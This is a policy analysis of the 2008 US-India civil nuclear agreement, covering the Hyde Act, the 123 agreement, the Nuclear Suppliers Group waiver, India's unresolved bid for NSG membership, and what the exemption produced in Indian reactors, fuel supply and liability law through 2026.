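American law already had a version of the suppliers' 1992 rule. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act requires a formal agreement before any significant nuclear trade with another country, and a non-nuclear-weapon state must accept full-scope safeguards to get one. Congress made an exception for India in the *Henry J. Hyde United States-India Peaceful Atomic Energy Cooperation Act of 2006*. The House passed the final version by 330 to 59 and the Senate by unanimous consent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation With India* (2007).

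The Hyde Act allowed the president to waive the full-scope safeguards requirement for India. He could also disregard anything India had done before 18 July 2005, including its past nuclear tests, that would otherwise have stopped exports. He first had to certify seven things, including a credible separation plan, permanent safeguards on the civilian plants, "substantial progress" on an Additional Protocol, and a consensus decision by the NSG to permit the trade.

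Bush applied these conditions leniently. In September 2008 he certified that India had filed its list of civilian plants with the IAEA. Eight days after he sent the agreement to Congress, an IAEA spokesperson said India had "not yet" done so, according to the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*. Congress let the agreement proceed, requiring only that the eventual list not be "materially inconsistent" with the plan India's parliament had seen in May 2006.

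The two governments finished the bilateral agreement, usually called the 123 agreement, in July 2007 (U.S. Department of State, *U.S and India Release Text of 123 Agreement*, 2007). It runs for 40 years and permits sales of reactors, components and low-enriched fuel, all under permanent safeguards. It also commits both governments not to let the agreement hinder any military activity India carries out with its own material and technology.

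Fuel supply mattered greatly to India because the United States and other suppliers had curtailed exports after its 1974 nuclear test. The United States agreed to support a strategic fuel reserve "over the lifetime of India's reactors". If supplies still failed, the two governments would convene friendly countries, such as Russia, France and Britain, to restore them. A large enough reserve would protect India from a fuel cutoff, the main penalty suppliers could impose after another test.

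India also received advance consent to reprocess fuel that had come from the United States or had passed through American equipment. The consent would take effect only after India built a new reprocessing plant under IAEA safeguards, and India could use the separated plutonium only in safeguarded facilities. The later arrangements allowed two such plants. *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement* (2010) notes that spent fuel had been accumulating at the American-built Tarapur station for nearly 40 years and would have to wait several more.

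### Where the Hyde Act and the 123 agreement differ

Congress wrote the Hyde Act before the negotiators had finished, and the agreement they produced departs from it in several places.

| Issue | Hyde Act | 123 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| An Indian test | The exemption lapses once the president determines that India has exploded a device | No clause on testing; either side can terminate on a year's notice and can stop cooperating sooner if consultations fail |
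| Fuel reserve | In proportion to "reasonable reactor operating requirements" | Large enough to cover disruption over the reactors' lifetime |
| Other suppliers | If American exports stop, Washington tries to stop other countries' exports too | If fuel supplies stop, Washington helps India find other suppliers |
| Enrichment and reprocessing technology | Only for multinational plants or joint work on a fuel cycle that resists proliferation | Possible if the two sides amend the agreement |
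| Iran | Washington seeks India's help in isolating Iran, and the president reports on it every year | No clause |

The conflict over other suppliers is the clearest, and Bush had already weakened Congress's position on it. The Hyde Act put the provision on other suppliers among its statements of policy, and Bush (2006), in *Statement on Signing the Henry J. Hyde United States-India Peaceful Atomic Energy*, wrote that signing the act did not mean he adopted those statements.

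The administration told Congress and India different things about fuel, or at least let them believe different things. In January 2008 it told a House committee, in answers it asked members to keep private, that the fuel assurances were not meant to "insulate India against the consequences of a nuclear explosive test". The committee's chairman, Howard Berman, released the answers that September. Singh's opponents then accused him of falsely suggesting that India would keep its foreign fuel if it tested again. A week later Bush told Congress that the fuel promises were political commitments, not legal ones.

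If India did test, American law would probably determine what happened to American trade, since each government carries out the agreement under its own national laws. Senator Richard Lugar, one of the bill's managers, said that if India resumed testing, "the 123 agreement is over". The Senate rejected an amendment that would have spelled this out, because the managers thought existing law was clear enough. The president would still have some discretion, since the exemption lapses only when he determines that a test has occurred.

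If India tested a nuclear weapon, the 123 agreement would make ending cooperation slow and expensive for the United States. Before ending the agreement, the two governments must consider whether a "changed security environment", or similar actions by other states, led to the dispute. That wording would cover an Indian test that followed a Chinese or Pakistani one. The United States could demand its reactors and fuel back, but it would first have to hold consultations, and it would have to pay fair market value. India's permission to reprocess American fuel would outlast the agreement, although either side can suspend the arrangements for reprocessing in exceptional circumstances. India would therefore lose future American supplies if it tested, but it might keep most of what it had already received.

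The House approved the agreement on 27 September 2008 by 298 votes to 117, and the Senate followed on 1 October by 86 to 13. Opposition in the House had nearly doubled since the final vote on the Hyde Act. Berman agreed to a quick vote only after Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, promised to make a new suppliers' rule her "highest priority". The rule would bar exports of enrichment and reprocessing equipment to states outside the NPT. The agreement entered into force on 6 December.

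### Why Washington wanted the deal

Officials talked a good deal about energy in public. *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation With India* (Squassoni 2006) lists reducing India's carbon emissions among the benefits they promoted. But India could have cut emissions in other ways, and energy alone does not explain why an American president would take on Congress and the suppliers' group for one country.

Ashley Tellis, a supporter of the deal at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, says the Bush administration wanted to help India become a major world power because strong countries on China's borders would limit what China could do in Asia. India was not an American ally and would have to stand up to China by itself, and Tellis sees its nuclear weapons as the basis of its ability to do so. He says Washington therefore left India's arsenal alone as long as it was safe and secure.

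Tellis was writing in 2023, when rivalry with China dominated American policy, and he may see the motive more clearly than officials did in 2005. Tellis himself says Bush changed course long before Washington came to regard China as its main competitor, and the joint statement does not mention China. Still, Tellis's explanation accounts for why the administration never made a halt in India's production of bomb material a condition of the deal, which the energy argument does not. If the administration wanted India to be able to deter China, a halt would have worked against that aim.

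Congress, by contrast, used the Hyde Act to make it American policy to seek an early moratorium on producing fissile material for weapons in India, Pakistan and China. It also described the deal as in the American interest if cooperation led India to "refrain from actions that would further the development of its nuclear weapons program".

### What supporters and critics predicted

Rice called the suppliers' decision to exempt India a "very big step forward for the nonproliferation framework". Taken as a prediction, her claim means that the rules as a whole would be stronger some years later, not just that India would have more reactors under inspection. Bush told Congress to expect more secure energy supplies, more business for American companies and "more robust nonproliferation efforts". The prediction about business can be tested against the sales figures of American reactor companies.

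Vilmos Cserveny, a senior IAEA official, made a more modest case. According to the leaked cable that Arms Control Law quotes, he admitted that some would call India's protocol a "Mickey Mouse Additional Protocol" but considered it another step towards bringing India into the mainstream. If he was right, India should have taken further steps after 2009, and those steps should have required larger concessions than the early ones.

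Tellis thought the important results would be strategic. His reasoning implies that India would become stronger against China and move closer to the United States. Both could happen even if the deal did nothing for the NPT.

Congress required a yearly report estimating how much uranium India mined, how much bomb material it produced and how many weapons it made. The report also had to analyse whether imported uranium had changed the pace of weapons production. If foreign fuel freed India's own uranium for bombs, production of weapons material should have sped up once imports arrived, although an increase could also have other causes.

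Sharon Squassoni, who had moved from Congress's research service to the Carnegie Endowment, thought the greater danger was to the rules themselves. In *All Eyes on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, Squassoni (2008) warned that an exemption without conditions would move the mainstream towards India instead of bringing India into it. She asked how suppliers could deny enrichment technology to anyone else if they could not deny it to a country outside the NPT. She also doubted that India would support new rules requiring NPT membership once it had a say in reviewing the suppliers' guidelines. Both warnings concern what the suppliers' group would do next, so they can be checked against its later rules.

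Squassoni's other warning, that sensitive technology bought for a civilian plant could help the military programme, is harder to check. Safeguards cover material and equipment but not what engineers know, so inspectors might not notice. She wanted suppliers to ban such sales, to stop all supply if India conducted a nuclear test, and to tie trade to India's promises of July 2005. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, whose analysis she cites, had noticed that earlier American drafts of the exemption tied trade to those promises but the latest one did not. Squassoni's fourth condition was that India declare an end to making fissile material for weapons, which she said all five nuclear-weapon states had already stopped doing.

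Some of the officials who worked on the deal's details also had doubts. The February 2009 cable reported that the IAEA's safeguards department and legal office saw India's weak Additional Protocol as a bad precedent for Pakistan and Brazil. They worried that Pakistan might ask for the same terms, and that Brazil, an NPT member in good standing, might refuse to sign anything stronger than India had.

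## The Nuclear Suppliers Group: the 2008 waiver and the stalled membership bids

American companies could not sell India a reactor until the Nuclear Suppliers Group changed its 1992 rule, and any of the group's 45 governments could block the change. *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Hibbs, 2017) describes how Russia had already sold India power reactors on the claim that a 1988 agreement exempted them. The United States asked for proof that the agreement had included a contract for those reactors, and Russia never supplied it. In 2001 Russia also sent fuel to the Tarapur station under the exception for the safe operation of existing plants. Nearly every other member thought this broke the guidelines, and Russia stopped in 2004. It invoked the exception again in 2006, after Bush had promised India an exemption, and this time few members objected.

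The Bush administration first considered asking the group to exempt India from the rule if India met certain criteria. Together with France and Russia, which also wanted to sell to India, it ended up insisting on an exception for India alone, with no criteria. China asked for "non-discrimination", which many members took as a request to consider its ally Pakistan too.

### August and September 2008

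In August 2008 the suppliers held a special meeting on an American draft of the waiver. *Missed Opportunity* (Squassoni 2008) reports that members proposed more than 50 amendments. The Arms Control Association reported that Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the objectors. They wanted nuclear trade with India to end if it tested again, and a ban on selling it certain technologies, including enrichment and reprocessing. India opposed both demands and insisted on a "clean" exemption.

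Bush and Singh were short of time. Bush had a few months left in office, and Squassoni thought the two leaders' successors were unlikely to push the deal very hard. Singh had already risked his coalition's survival on it. The suppliers met again in Vienna on 4 September for a two-day meeting that ran into a third day, while Rice lobbied foreign officials by telephone. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out the longest.

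On 5 September Mukherjee, India's external affairs minister, issued a statement that repeated India's existing pledges on testing and an Additional Protocol. It contained no new promise, but it gave the objectors a dated public statement that the waiver could cite. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the waiver by consensus the next day, according to its *NSG Public Statement* (2008). A diplomat told Reuters that there was "complete silence" afterwards and that many governments had felt pressured by the Americans.

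Any of the three could formally have stopped the waiver, but a small country that did so would have had to defend its veto to the United States, France, Russia and India all at once. Squassoni doubted that smaller countries could object for long when the biggest suppliers expected to profit, though she thought the form of the exemption had still been open. Members were also negotiating a separate rule to restrict enrichment and reprocessing exports to all countries, and one draft criterion would have limited those exports to NPT members. Many governments expected that criterion to pass, which helped the Americans persuade the objectors to leave a specific ban on such exports out of the Indian text.

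Squassoni counted about a dozen changes between the American draft and the final version and called them superficial, but one was probably more important. The latest American draft had not tied trade to India's promises, but the final text refers to the commitments India repeated on 5 September, so the negotiators must have added that reference in the last two days. Tying trade to India's promises was the only one of Squassoni's four conditions that the objectors got in any form.

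### The waiver, clause by clause

The IAEA circulated the waiver to its member states as the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008). The document is a little over a page long and has five numbered paragraphs.

Paragraph 1 lists five aims of the members. Four are general, such as averting the further spread of nuclear weapons. In the fifth, members "note the energy needs of India". This is the only one specific to India, and many other countries also need energy. Another government could not learn from the paragraph what it would have to do to get the same treatment.

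In paragraph 2 the members "have taken note of steps that India has voluntarily taken". The seven steps closely follow what Singh promised Bush in July 2005, from separating civilian plants to continuing the moratorium on testing. Since the members only took note of voluntary steps, the paragraph does not oblige India to do anything.

Paragraph 3 contains the exemption, and its opening words were the most heavily disputed. The members adopted the new policy "based on the commitments and actions mentioned above", as India had reiterated them on 5 September, and "without prejudice to national positions thereon". Several governments argued that the first phrase made India's conduct a condition. New Zealand said it expected the exemption to "become null and void" if India tested, and Ireland and Japan made similar statements. But the second phrase lets each government keep its own view of what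 India had committed to and what should follow if India broke those commitments. New Zealand could therefore join the consensus without giving up its reading, and a government that wanted to keep selling after a test could reject that reading without breaching the text.

Paragraph 3(a) allows members to sell India trigger-list goods, which are made specially for nuclear use, "notwithstanding paragraphs 4(a), 4(b) and 4(c)" of the guidelines. Those three paragraphs contain the full-scope safeguards rule and its two older exceptions. Suppliers to India therefore no longer needed an argument like the one Russia had made over Tarapur. The goods must be for peaceful use in civilian plants under IAEA safeguards, and the rest of the guidelines still apply. Sales of sensitive technology remain subject to paragraphs 6 and 7, under which suppliers were asked at the time to "exercise restraint" over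 enrichment and reprocessing. Paragraph 3(b) gives India a parallel exemption for dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses.

Under paragraph 3(c), members must tell each other at every annual meeting which trigger-list exports to India they have approved. They are also invited, but not required, to share information about their bilateral agreements with India. Because governments report sales after approving them, other members can complain about a sale but cannot stop it. The paragraph does not require anyone to publish the reports. Claudia Vieira Santos, the Brazilian ambassador who chaired the group in 2023 and 2024, wrote that members were still exchanging information on all aspects of the India statement in July 2023 (Vieira Santos, in *Chair's Corner*).

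Two other provisions have the group's chair consult India, even though India is not a member. One calls for regular consultation, and the other, paragraph 4, asks the chair to consult India about changes to the guidelines so that India can keep following them. India can therefore comment on a new rule before the members adopt it, but it cannot block the rule.

The 2008 waiver exempted India from the suppliers' policy but did not change the treaty's own export rule. The Zangger Committee, an informal group of 39 exporting states that interprets that rule, asks only for safeguards on the exported goods and the nuclear material they handle when the buyer is outside the treaty. The NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026) reprints the committee's account of these conditions, which are weaker than the rule the suppliers waived. A government could therefore sell India a safeguarded reactor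 without breaking the NPT. The critics' better argument was that such a sale undercut the bargain behind the treaty.

### Why one government can keep the waiver in force

The objectors had wanted trade to stop automatically after an Indian test. Paragraph 3(e) instead requires the members to meet if one or more of them consider that "circumstances have arisen which require consultations", and then to follow the guidelines' ordinary consultation procedure. A single government can therefore force a discussion, but the group decides by consensus, so any member with reactors or fuel to sell could block a decision to end the exemption.

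An automatic clause would have ended the exemption on the day India tested a nuclear device, and India's supporters would have needed every member's consent to restore it. Because the group decides by consensus, any member can block a change to an existing decision. That rule, which had kept the ban on nuclear trade with India in place until 6 September 2008, has since made the exemption hard to revoke. Hibbs therefore considers the risk that suppliers will revoke the waiver minimal. If India joined the group, it could block revocation itself.

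India could still lose trade if it tested. The waiver says that members "may" sell, and each government still licenses its own exports, so New Zealand or Japan could stop selling on its own authority, and American law would probably end American trade. But these would be national decisions, and another supplier could take over the lost business. Critics in Washington saw this weakness too. Berman had written to Rice in August that he found it "incomprehensible" that the administration would seek an exemption with few or none of the Hyde Act's conditions. Squassoni noted that the waiver left American companies under tighter limits than their foreign competitors.

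### Conditions that came back

The suppliers took almost three more years to adopt the rule on enrichment and reprocessing exports that Rice had promised Berman and that the Americans had used to reassure the objectors. Senator Russell Feingold had proposed delaying the American agreement with India until the suppliers had banned these exports to states outside the NPT, but the Senate's foreign relations committee rejected his amendment by 15 votes to 4.

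Members agreed on the rule in the Netherlands in June 2011, after seven years of debate that began with the exposure of the network through which the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan sold enrichment technology. According to World Politics Review's *NSG's India Waiver Highlights Flawed U.S. Approach*, suppliers were expected under the 1978 guidelines to show restraint and to obtain assurances that a plant would not make weapons-usable uranium without the supplier's consent. The new criteria require the buyer to adhere to the NPT and to have an Additional Protocol or a similarly satisfactory arrangement, such as the joint safeguards agreement that Argentina and Brazil have with the IAEA.

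The criteria did not name India, but India could not meet the first one without giving up its weapons. Indian newspapers and opposition parties immediately accused the suppliers of reversing the 2008 waiver. They had a point about the effect, since India had asked for a clean exemption and now faced a ban on the most sensitive goods. But the waiver had left such sales subject to paragraphs 6 and 7 of the guidelines. Members could tighten those paragraphs without reopening the waiver itself, which would have required the consent of every government that wanted it left alone.

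The 2011 rule counts against Squassoni's warning that the exemption would make enrichment technology harder to deny to anyone else. Within three years of the exemption, the suppliers had agreed to deny the technology to every state outside the treaty, despite India's right to be consulted. But they gave up little by doing so. In September 2008, Ireland had stated that it understood from other governments that no member intended at that time to sell India this technology.

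The condition on testing returned only in individual suppliers' agreements with India. A side note to Japan's 2016 nuclear agreement with India provided that an Indian test would automatically suspend cooperation, according to the Arms Control Association's *NSG Membership Proposal Would Undermine Nonproliferation*. Japan had stated its view in 2008, but the 2016 note was a text agreed with India. It covers only Japan's cooperation. Other suppliers could have asked for the same condition in their own agreements, where no third country could block it, but a supplier that asks for more than its competitors may lose the sale.

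### What a seat would be worth

In 2010 the United States announced that it would support India's admission to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and three similar export-control groups, one for missiles, one for conventional arms and dual-use goods, and one for chemical and biological materials. India joined the other three between 2016 and 2018. None of those three requires its members to belong to the NPT.

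Hibbs, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks membership in the group would probably not affect India's supply of foreign equipment, uranium or engineering services, because the 2008 waiver already allows these imports. A seat would give India a part in writing the rules, a veto over changes, and standing as a responsible nuclear power. Because the suppliers had already allowed the trade, they could now offer mainly status, which left them in a weak position to ask for more concessions.

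The group's admission rules left open whether a state outside the NPT could join. In *Toward a Nuclear Suppliers Group Policy for States Not Party to the NPT*, Hibbs (2016) explains that the rules list "factors" for members to consider rather than criteria that an applicant must satisfy. These factors include adherence to the NPT or an equivalent agreement, an effective system of export controls, and support for international efforts against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Still, every government that has joined since France signed the treaty in 1992 either already belonged to the treaty or had accepted full-scope safeguards.

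### Two sets of conditions

Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, tried to turn the factors into criteria. The Carnegie Endowment's *NSG Membership* (2011) sets out fourteen conditions that he thought any state outside the treaty should meet before joining the group. He accepted that the 2008 exemption had already done damage but thought good membership conditions could repair some of it.

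Several of Goldschmidt's conditions would have put India under the same duties as the five nuclear-weapon states. India would have had to accept the treaty's articles on not spreading weapons, safeguarding exports and disarmament, and ratify an Additional Protocol. All its new nuclear plants outside existing military sites would have had to be eligible for inspection, which he acknowledged went beyond anything India had agreed to. Under his export conditions, India could sell listed goods to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if the buyer had full-scope safeguards and an Additional Protocol and was meeting its non-proliferation obligations. India would also need laws to enforce the suppliers' guidelines, and would have to tell the IAEA and the other members when it refused to export an unlisted item because it was suspicious of the buyer.

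Goldschmidt would also require applicants to have ratified the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, though their ratification would take effect only when the United States and China ratified too. Until the treaty came into force, applicants would have to observe a moratorium on nuclear testing. They would also have to support immediate talks to ban the production of fissile material for weapons, with the aim of finishing within five years. The remaining conditions covered compliance with safeguards agreements and Security Council resolutions, missile exports, and two conventions on nuclear security and terrorism.

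He conceded that existing members might not meet all of these conditions themselves. India, which had complained about unequal rules for decades, could easily object to this. He answered that an applicant without full-scope safeguards was already asking for an exemption from the group's main requirement, so members could fairly ask for something in its place.

India and Pakistan formally applied in 2016. At their meeting in Seoul on 23 and 24 June, the group's members decided only to continue discussing the "technical, legal and political aspects" of admitting states outside the treaty (World Nuclear News, *No decision on India's NSG membership*, 2016). Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat who had chaired the group and now heads the IAEA, then led the consultations. He worked closely with American officials, who wanted India admitted before Barack Obama left office in January 2017.

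On 6 December Grossi circulated a two-page draft with nine commitments for applicants outside the treaty. The table compares his draft with Goldschmidt's conditions and with what the members noted in 2008.

| Subject | Noted in the 2008 waiver | Goldschmidt, 2011 | Grossi's draft, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | India continues a unilateral moratorium | Moratorium, plus ratification of the test ban treaty, effective once the United States and China ratify | Commitment not to test, plus a description of the applicant's policy on the test ban treaty |
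| Civilian plants | India separates them and declares them to the IAEA | All new plants outside existing military sites eligible for safeguards | Strict separation; safeguards on declared plants and on future ones that the applicant and the IAEA find eligible |
| Additional Protocol | Commitment to sign one for civilian plants | Ratified | In force for civilian plants |
| Material for bombs | Readiness to work towards a treaty | Support for immediate talks, to finish within five years | No specific commitment |
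| Disarmament | No commitment | Same duty to negotiate as the nuclear-weapon states | Commitment to work towards the total elimination of nuclear weapons |
| Later applicants | No commitment | No commitment | Applicant would join a consensus to admit another state outside the treaty |

Grossi also asked applicants to promise that they would not use imported goods, or anything derived from them, in plants without safeguards.

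The Arms Control Association, which had obtained the draft, objected that it would require nothing of India beyond what India had promised in September 2008. That is mostly right, but the draft went slightly further in two ways. Its "commitment not to conduct any nuclear explosive test" is stronger than a moratorium that India can end when it likes. It also gave the IAEA a part in deciding which future civilian plants were eligible for safeguards, a decision that India's existing agreement leaves to India. How much either change mattered would have depended on how India worded its reply, and the association was right that the draft left much open to interpretation.

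The association's best criticism concerned the test ban treaty. Every member of the group had signed it, so members could have asked India and Pakistan to sign without demanding more than they had accepted themselves. Grossi's draft asked only for an account of the applicant's plans. It also did not make expulsion automatic if a member tested a nuclear weapon. As in the 2008 waiver, the members would consult, and consultations "can result" in suspended trade or a loss of membership. The association recalled that in 2006 Obama, then a senator, had sought assurances that an Indian test would end American nuclear trade with India.

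### The promise not to block Pakistan

Members worried that if they admitted India first, India would use its new veto to keep Pakistan out permanently. Under Grossi's ninth commitment, which addressed this concern, an applicant outside the treaty would agree to "join a consensus of all other Participating Governments" on the merits of any similar application. Hibbs reports that India agreed in principle not to block Pakistan's admission.

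India's promise would have been less useful to Pakistan than it looks. It would have applied only once every other member was ready to admit Pakistan, and any of them could still have refused. Even as a member, Pakistan would have needed its own waiver from the full-scope safeguards rule to buy reactors, and Grossi's wording covered only membership applications. India could therefore have kept its promise and still blocked the waiver, while itself having both membership and access to nuclear trade.

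Hibbs also argues that a member with no vote on one subject would weaken the consensus rule for everyone. The rule began as a concession to France in 1975. Forty years later, members were trying to write an exception to it so that one exempted state could not use it against another.

The group did not adopt Grossi's draft. One government objected to it on procedural grounds, and others suspected that it favoured India over Pakistan despite its general wording.

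### What China wanted

China had called for non-discrimination since the first talks about India, but did not block the 2008 waiver. It took a harder position on membership. Participants in the group told Hibbs that China encouraged Pakistan to apply in step with India, and made clear that it would not admit India without opening the way for Pakistan. China argued that admitting one state from outside the treaty would discriminate against the others unless the same criteria applied to all.

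There are good reasons to think China wanted more than criteria. By 2015 it was telling other members that it would not support India's entry while the United States kept China out of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a dispute unrelated to India's nuclear record. Its foreign ministry later said that India would first have to join the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state. That condition would also keep Pakistan out if applied equally, and many members concluded that China was not serious about getting its ally in. One participant thought China's real concern was that India would use membership to support its claim to a permanent seat on the Security Council. India might also have competed with China to sell reactors.

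China may not have been the only obstacle to India's bid in 2016, though by some accounts it was. American lobbying had worn down most of the other doubters by the end of that year, but Hibbs found in 2024 that several important suppliers in Europe, North America and the Asia-Pacific did not yet favour admitting either India or Pakistan. Some of them officially supported India in principle. Those governments could avoid a quarrel with India as long as China was objecting.

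### One country's record or a rule for every applicant

India wants the group to judge its application solely on India's own qualifications, and there is a reasonable case for that. The group exists to get countries that can sell nuclear goods to follow common rules, and the number of such countries is growing. One member estimated in 2011 that 110 states could supply the goods on the group's dual-use list, and more than half of them were outside the group. India has an advanced nuclear industry, but a requirement to join the NPT would exclude it for as long as it keeps its weapons. Its record also differs from Pakistan's. India bought a good deal for its programme in defiance of the suppliers' rules, but the concern about its exports has never been that it sold to countries seeking a bomb, whereas Khan sold Pakistan's enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. If the group decides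 on one country at a time, it can take such differences into account and ask for concessions that suit the case. At a workshop in Vienna in January 2015, some participants wanted to offer India that kind of deal.

Supporters of this approach can also point to France, which helped found the group while it was outside the treaty. Other suppliers hoped that membership would discourage it from helping other countries get the bomb. The precedent is weaker for India because the suppliers expected France to sign the treaty eventually, and the treaty allowed France, but not India, to join with its weapons.

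One argument for general criteria is that without them, governments let unrelated interests influence membership decisions. Hibbs warned in February 2016 that if the group treated India as a special case, members would argue for or against it on grounds unrelated to export controls, and powerful states would apply pressure through their other dealings. At the time, he noted, no member had ever blocked an applicant for reasons of national interest. Within a year, the United States was pressing members to admit India before a presidential term ended, and China was bargaining over missiles. Hibbs also expected a second special decision for India to deepen distrust among countries inside the treaty, many of which had objected to the first.

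Criteria would also give other applicants something to work towards. Pakistan could sign a test ban treaty or accept wider inspections, but it cannot become a democracy of a billion people that the United States wants as a partner against China. Goldschmidt's conditions are demanding, but an applicant could meet all of them by changing what it does from now on. China's condition for India, joining the treaty, is in theory open to every country, but an applicant with nuclear weapons would have to give them up. Grossi's draft was general in form but too lenient, because India could claim to have met nearly all of it before he wrote it.

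Politics can still influence decisions made under general criteria, since governments can write the criteria with a particular applicant in mind and can refuse an applicant that meets them. But criteria make favouritism easier to see. Members could tell that Grossi's draft suited India because they could compare its demands with what India and Pakistan had each already done. On balance, the case for criteria seems stronger, particularly because the group already has most of what it needs from India. The main benefit of admitting a supplier is that it follows the guidelines, which India had already agreed to do in 2008. Israel has also told the group that it adheres to the guidelines, though it has never been a member. Hibbs asks why other states outside the treaty could not do the same.

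Admitting India would also raise a difficulty that the waiver avoided. In 2008 the members' representatives said that the waiver did not recognise India as a nuclear-weapon state. The group's guidelines set out principles for exports to all non-nuclear-weapon states, which include India. If India joined the group and took part in its decisions, members would have to decide whether those principles still applied to it, and might have to amend the guidelines or write their own definition of a nuclear-weapon state.

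### The bids in 2026

The group still had 48 members in May 2026, according to its slides for the NPT's review conference (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). The slides list "a common, non-discriminatory standard" for transfers as one of its goals. The group has made no decision on any new member since 2018. Jordan and Namibia, which are both inside the treaty, are also waiting, so the delay isn't limited to states that refused to sign. In 2025, Namibia's cabinet was sending a minister to Vienna to lobby for its application, according to Graig's *Namibia to join Nuclear Suppliers Group*.

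The group now says almost nothing in public about India's and Pakistan's membership bids. The chair's statement after its July 2025 meeting in Cape Town did not mention them (South Africa's Department of International Relations and Cooperation, *Chair's Statement, Plenary Meeting of the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, 2025). Neither did the Argentine ambassador when he reviewed the group's work since 2022 for the NPT review conference (Tropepi, *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi, on behalf of the Chair*, 2026).

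Six days after the Cape Town meeting ended, an Indian minister told parliament that India's application was still under consideration. He said that no member explicitly opposed it, as far as India could gather, but that some had raised "procedural objections", ostensibly because India was outside the NPT. India had no plan to sign the treaty to join the NSG, according to the Department of Atomic Energy's *India's Application for Membership to the NSG* (2025).

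India is still gathering support one government at a time. In June 2026, during a visit by Prime Minister Narendra Modi, Slovakia, a member of the group since before the 2008 waiver, reaffirmed its "constructive approach" to Indian membership (The Tribune's *Slovakia reaffirms "constructive approach" for India's Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*). Hibbs judged in 2024 that neither India nor Pakistan would get in without an understanding between India and China, and that neither India nor China was then pressing the group to decide.

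## What the exception produced in India

India could use the 2008 exemption without joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group. By September 2026 it was operating 24 power reactors with a capacity of 8.78 gigawatts, according to IANS's *India, France double down on power sector cooperation* (2026), up from 15 reactors and 3.3 gigawatts in 2006. None of the 24 is an import ordered after the exemption. India built most of the additions itself, and the only two imports among them, Russian reactors at Kudankulam, were already under construction in 2006. The exemption affected India's fuel supply sooner.

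### Uranium and reactors

India was running out of uranium when Bush and Singh made their deal. "The truth is, we were desperate," an Indian official told the BBC that month, adding that the country had fuel only until the end of 2006. The Planning Commission blamed the falling output of India's reactors on a lack of fuel.

After 2008 India could buy uranium abroad for its safeguarded reactors. Canada agreed in 2015 to sell it some. Australia and India did not finalise the arrangement that allows long-term exports until July 2026, as IANS's *Pact with Australia paves way for India's nuclear power projects* (2026) reported. Russia has gone furthest, giving India a good part of the lifetime fuel security it had sought from the United States. Under a 2024 contract, Russia will supply fuel for the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam throughout their lives, according to World Nuclear News'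 *Fuel manufactured for Kudankulam 4's initial loading* (2026).

Russia is also the only foreign country building reactors in India. It connected the first two at Kudankulam to the grid in 2013 and 2016 and has four more under construction. Rosatom's chief executive said start-up work on the third could begin in spring 2027 (RIA Novosti, *Лихачев анонсировал пуск третьего блока АЭС "Куданкулам" в Индии*, 2026). Workers installed the fifth reactor's pressure vessel in June 2026 (World Nuclear News, *Reactor pressure vessel installed at Indian nuclear plant*, 2026). In September, Rosatom also offered India a larger model and small modular reactors (Hindustan Times, *Russia's Rosatom offers advanced reactors to support India's 100 GW nuclear goal*, 2026).

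Even these four reactors may not have needed the exemption. The whole Kudankulam project runs under the 1988 agreement that Russia had used to justify the first two reactors. Russia might have stretched that agreement to cover more, though other suppliers would have objected.

French and American companies have built no reactors in India under the exception. France's state-owned utility, EDF, has been negotiating for years over six large reactors at Jaitapur, on India's west coast. When its chief executive met Indian officials in September 2026, their statement still called the project a "proposed deployment". The American company Westinghouse has discussed six reactors in the state of Andhra Pradesh, in talks that Tellis called "largely desultory". Bush had told Congress to expect business for American companies, but they have not sold India a power reactor in the eighteen years since the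 exception.

### The liability law and its replacement

A law that India's parliament passed in 2010 is largely to blame. Under the usual international standard, the operator of a nuclear plant is solely liable for an accident, so that victims get paid quickly and suppliers know their risk. Singh's government introduced a bill along those lines. While parliament was debating it, India's Supreme Court ruled on the settlement for the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's chemical plant in Bhopal, which had killed thousands of people. After that, few politicians wanted to protect foreign suppliers. Singh had no majority of his own, and the opposition, led by the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), was hostile to the nuclear deal. The final law let an operator who had paid compensation for an accident seek money from suppliers of defective equipment.

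The government tried to reassure suppliers without changing the law. It published explanations of how far their liability went and promised an insurance pool. But the courts, rather than the government, would decide who paid after an accident. Tellis notes that India's state nuclear company also refused to write the liability limits into its contracts, saying the law already contained them. A supplier could reasonably wonder why, if that was true, the company would not include them.

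Russia sold reactors under the same law because its government could absorb the risk. That supports the view that the law stopped private American companies. The law explains the French case less well, since EDF also has government backing. Cost was probably a large part of the problem. Around the time of the deal, a former head of India's atomic energy department warned that electricity from a French reactor would be too expensive for Indian consumers. Solar and wind power later gave India's government other options.

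In December 2025 the BJP, now in government, replaced the 2010 liability law, which its members had helped to shape. World Nuclear News' *India's nuclear-focused SHANTI Bill completes legislative process* reports that Parliament passed the SHANTI Act (Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India) within four days and that the president signed it on 20 December. The act repeals the 2010 law and the 1962 law that kept private companies out of nuclear power. It sets graded limits on operators' liability and drops the clause on suppliers' defective equipment. Private companies may now own and run plants, though the government keeps the most sensitive work for itself.

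A company still cannot get a licence until the government finishes the rules. In July 2026 ministers told parliament that they had granted no private licences, according to webindia123's *Govt informs Parliament no private nuclear licences granted* (2026). The atomic energy department published draft rules on 14 August and took comments until 4 September. Under the draft, the regulator in the country of origin must have approved a foreign design, and at least one reactor of that design must already be operating, according to World Nuclear News' *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules* (2026). Westinghouse's and EDF's large reactors meet that test. Holtec, an American company that wants to sell small reactors in India, would first have to get one running elsewhere.

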